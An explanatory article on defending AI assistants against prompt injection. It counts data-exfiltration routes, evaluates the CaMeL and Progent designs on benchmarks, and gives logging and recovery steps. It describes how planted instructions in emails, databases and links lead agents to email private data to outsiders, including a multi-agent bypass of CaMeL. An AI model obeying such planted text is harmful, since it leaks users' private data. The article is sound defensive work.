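Varonis cites the programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta", the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An assistant that reads strangers' text already has the untrusted content. The product owner can count the routes for data theft by multiplying the number of private sources by the number of ways to send data out.

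Suppose Maria's assistant can read her mail, calendar, files, team chat and saved memory. It can send data out by fetching a web page or sending an email. Five sources and two ways to send data out make ten routes by which her data can leave. The table adds one restriction at a time.

| Restriction | Routes left | Useful function lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10: all five sources, by web fetch or email | None |
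| Disconnect team chat | 8: mail, calendar, files and memory, by either way out | Answers that draw on team messages |
| Close files and memory for this task | 4: mail and calendar, by either way out | Comparing the invoice with a saved quote, or using her stored preferences |
| Remove permission to send email | 2: mail and calendar, by web fetch | Replying to the plumber for her |
| Block web fetches once the task has read private data | 0 | Checking the plumber's website after reading the invoice |

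At the start, removing a way out closes five routes, while removing a source closes two. If Maria can accept only one restriction, she should usually give up a way out. But some routes are more harmful than others, so it may be better to remove a mailbox full of password-reset links first.

The last restriction is less limiting than turning off web fetches altogether, because the assistant can still read the plumber's website before it opens her mail. Hostile text on the site could then influence the rest of the task, but the assistant would have no listed way to send out what it found. The text could still cause a false answer or a wrong calendar entry.

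Requiring approval before each email would leave the count at ten routes, because the count assumes that approval has failed. Overlooking a way for data to leave distorts the count more. If the page also loads images from addresses in the assistant's answers, there are 15 routes at the start, and two remain after every restriction in the table is applied. PromptArmor found that Rovo loads such images, but did not demonstrate a theft that way. Varonis lists link previews, webhooks (automatic messages from one service to another), logs and other connectors as further possible ways out.

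### CaMeL: planning before reading

Maria can't be expected to work out new permissions for every request. Two research designs from 2025 work them out automatically and enforce them with ordinary software outside the model.

Debenedetti and colleagues built CaMeL, short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning", on a pattern that Willison proposed in 2023. CaMeL divides the work between two language models, as *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension, explains. A privileged model receives the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A quarantined model extracts information from untrusted text but has no tools. An interpreter runs the program, calls the tools and labels each value with its origin and permitted uses. It checks these labels against the product's policies before every tool call.

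For Maria, the privileged model would plan to search her mail for the invoice, have the quarantined model extract the due date, and create a calendar entry. The privileged model writes this plan before any model reads the invoice, so an instruction hidden there to forward her mailbox can't add a step. The instruction could still make the quarantined model return the wrong date. If the plan included emailing an address taken from the invoice, an attacker could change the address, and a policy would have to block the assistant from sending her private data there.

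Early accounts of CaMeL's results were favourable. *AgentDojo*, a common benchmark for prompt injection, has 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attacker goals in settings such as office work and banking. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks with "comparable task performance". *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) puts task completion at 67%, but its citation for this figure leads to a different paper.

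In newer tests, CaMeL reduced task completion by more than "comparable" suggests. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested five models on 112 multi-step professional tasks from another benchmark, AssetOpsBench. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The researchers had already documented the format of every tool's output. CaMeL requires this because the privileged model must write its program before it sees any output.

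The same study found a way around CaMeL when one agent gives work to another. Three agents, each protected by CaMeL, had to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. One coordinated the work, one read a database and one sent messages. The researchers planted an instruction in the database. The coordinator put the resulting summary into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as its user's instruction, so it also emailed the applicants' data to an outside address. A prompt-carrying link exploits the same mistake, since a stranger's text arrives where the system expects the user's.

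The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents separately, and its interpreter rejects any instruction that contains tool output. The tests used a version of AgentDojo that divides the work among several agents, with 949 attack attempts for each model and configuration.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
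| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Most of the improvement came from two older models. The newer ones had few successful attacks left to prevent, yet CaMeL still made them complete fewer tasks. CaMeL can still help protect strong models, because an attacker can adapt to a particular model, and Peters-Gill and colleagues cite large-scale testing in which attacks succeeded against every frontier model covered. CaMeL's protection against added steps doesn't depend on the model detecting an attack. The researchers ran all these tests without security policies, so the results measure only the effect of separating planning from reading. Policies would probably stop more attacks but also block more legitimate work.

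Tallam and Miller also point out that CaMeL roughly doubles the number of model calls. They estimate that reading ten emails could take more than ten seconds at GPT-4's speed. Someone also has to write and maintain a policy for every tool. Data can still leak without appearing in any tool call's arguments. If a program fetches a harmless page once for each unit of a secret number, the site's owner can learn the number by counting the requests.

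Tallam and Miller object that CaMeL assumes the user wrote the initial prompt. This matters most for hidden link options. If a link submits its own text, the privileged model will plan what the attacker asked for, and only CaMeL's policies can stop it. Tallam and Miller propose screening prompts for suspicious phrases, but they also report that keyword filters block fewer than 30% of new attack strategies. The source label that the server attaches to a prompt is a better basis for deciding whether to trust it.

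### Progent: permissions that shrink

A vendor that wants to use CaMeL has to rebuild its assistant. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) leaves the assistant unchanged and puts a check between it and its tools. The check follows a policy, a list of rules about tool names and arguments, and blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the policy from the user's request before the assistant reads anything else, and proposes changes to the policy as the work goes on.

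For Maria's request, the initial policy might allow a mail search limited to the plumber's address and a calendar entry without guests. Once the model finds the due date in the invoice, it could narrow the calendar rule to that date. If hidden text makes the model propose a rule for sending email, Progent requires approval first.

Progent distinguishes these two changes mathematically. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that policy P allows, a change from P to P′ takes effect automatically only when

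A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Without approval, the new policy must not allow any call that the old one blocked. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true, looks for such a call. If it finds one, the change is an expansion and needs approval. Hostile text may influence the model that proposes a change, but it doesn't affect this comparison, so permissions can't expand between approvals.

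Some expansions are legitimate. In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks the assistant to do whatever an email from Alice lists. A policy can't allow the right tools until the assistant has read the email. An attacker's instruction can also arrive by email and lead to an expansion, so someone still has to distinguish it from a request like Alice's. On AgentDojo, 6% of policy updates needed such a decision.

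With GPT-4o as both the assistant and the policy writer, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 70.3% to 3.9% on the ASB benchmark. The assistant completed about as many ordinary tasks as it did without Progent. Most of the remaining ASB attacks used malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools, and handwritten rules stopped them all.

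In these main tests, Progent accepted every expansion to imitate a careless user, so the solver's comparison blocked nothing and the improvement came from the policies the model wrote. The initial policy alone reduced the AgentDojo rate to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the initial policy and each expansion, no attacks succeeded. But that person removed every bad rule, whereas most testers in Anthropic's study approved a dangerous command. With ordinary users, the rate would probably be closer to 1.0% than to zero.

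*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent for covering only tool calls, which leaves out attacks on the assistant's written answers, and for depending on correct policies. Shi and colleagues acknowledge both limits. The critique adds that hostile tool results could cause an update to loosen the rules. The approver would have to accept the looser rules, but the main tests show that a product may be set to accept every such change.

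Progent also assumes that the user's request can be trusted, so if the request came from a malicious link, the policy would allow what the link asked for. Fixed rules can prevent this because Progent applies them before the task's policy, which can't override them. A rule against sending mail to new recipients would hold whatever the link requested. Whoever writes these rules should be careful with lists of harmless "read-only" tools. In the AgentDojo test, Shi and colleagues allowed non-sensitive read-only tools for every task. A web fetch may look read-only, but it also sends data out.

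Progent can restrict a message to one recipient, but only CaMeL's labels track whether the text contains private data from another source. Progent is much easier to add to an existing product, and Shi and colleagues tried it with four common agent systems. The reported attack rates don't show which design is safer, because the tests used different models and conditions. Most vendors would do well to start with Progent's fixed rules. Rebuilding an assistant around CaMeL is worthwhile if the assistant handles both secrets and text from strangers, and its tasks are predictable enough to plan in advance.

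### Logging and recovery

If an attack gets through anyway, investigators need to know which conversations an outsider started. The chat history may not show them. In PromptArmor's demonstration, a user who reopened the chat saw Rovo's suggested ticket changes and no sign that data had left. The server should therefore keep a log that neither the model nor the page can edit, and record:

- how each prompt started, such as by typing, a link, another device or a scheduled job
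- the source of all other text that entered the conversation
- every tool call, with its full arguments and the connector it used
- every outside address that the assistant or its page requested, including images
- what each approval request showed, which device answered and how quickly
- every change to memory, connectors and approval settings

Very fast approvals can reveal that a script is answering the prompts, because a person rarely reads and accepts several commands within a second of each appearing. A security team can also set an alert for any conversation that starts from a link and in which the assistant reads private mail and then contacts a new site. Varonis recommends occasionally testing how the organisation responds to a planted prompt.

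These logs are sensitive because an address used in a theft contains the stolen data. Few people should have access to them, but the vendor shouldn't delete them too soon. The CoSnitch fix took eight months, so a log covering only the last 30 days would have been little help in finding earlier attacks.

Users also need to know in advance how to cut off access. The Hacker News noticed that the Dispatch help page tells people to learn how to disconnect the feature quickly before they turn it on, but doesn't explain how. If Maria suspects that someone has used her assistant, she or her company's security team should work in this order:

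1. Stop all running and scheduled tasks. Closing the tab may not be enough, as CoSnitch showed.
2. Remove any suspicious browser extension. Otherwise it could use her new session as soon as she signs in again.
3. Revoke the connectors, both in the assistant and in the security settings of the mail provider or other service. Changing her password for the assistant may leave those grants working.
4. Sign out of all sessions and change the password.
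5. Save a copy of the assistant's memory as evidence, then delete any note she doesn't recognise. A password change doesn't clear memory.
6. Check what the assistant could have altered, including sent mail, forwarding rules, shared files, calendar guests and its own approval settings.
7. Replace any passwords or keys that appeared in messages or files the assistant could read.

She should reconnect her accounts only after checking the memory, because a planted note could otherwise use the restored access in her next conversation.
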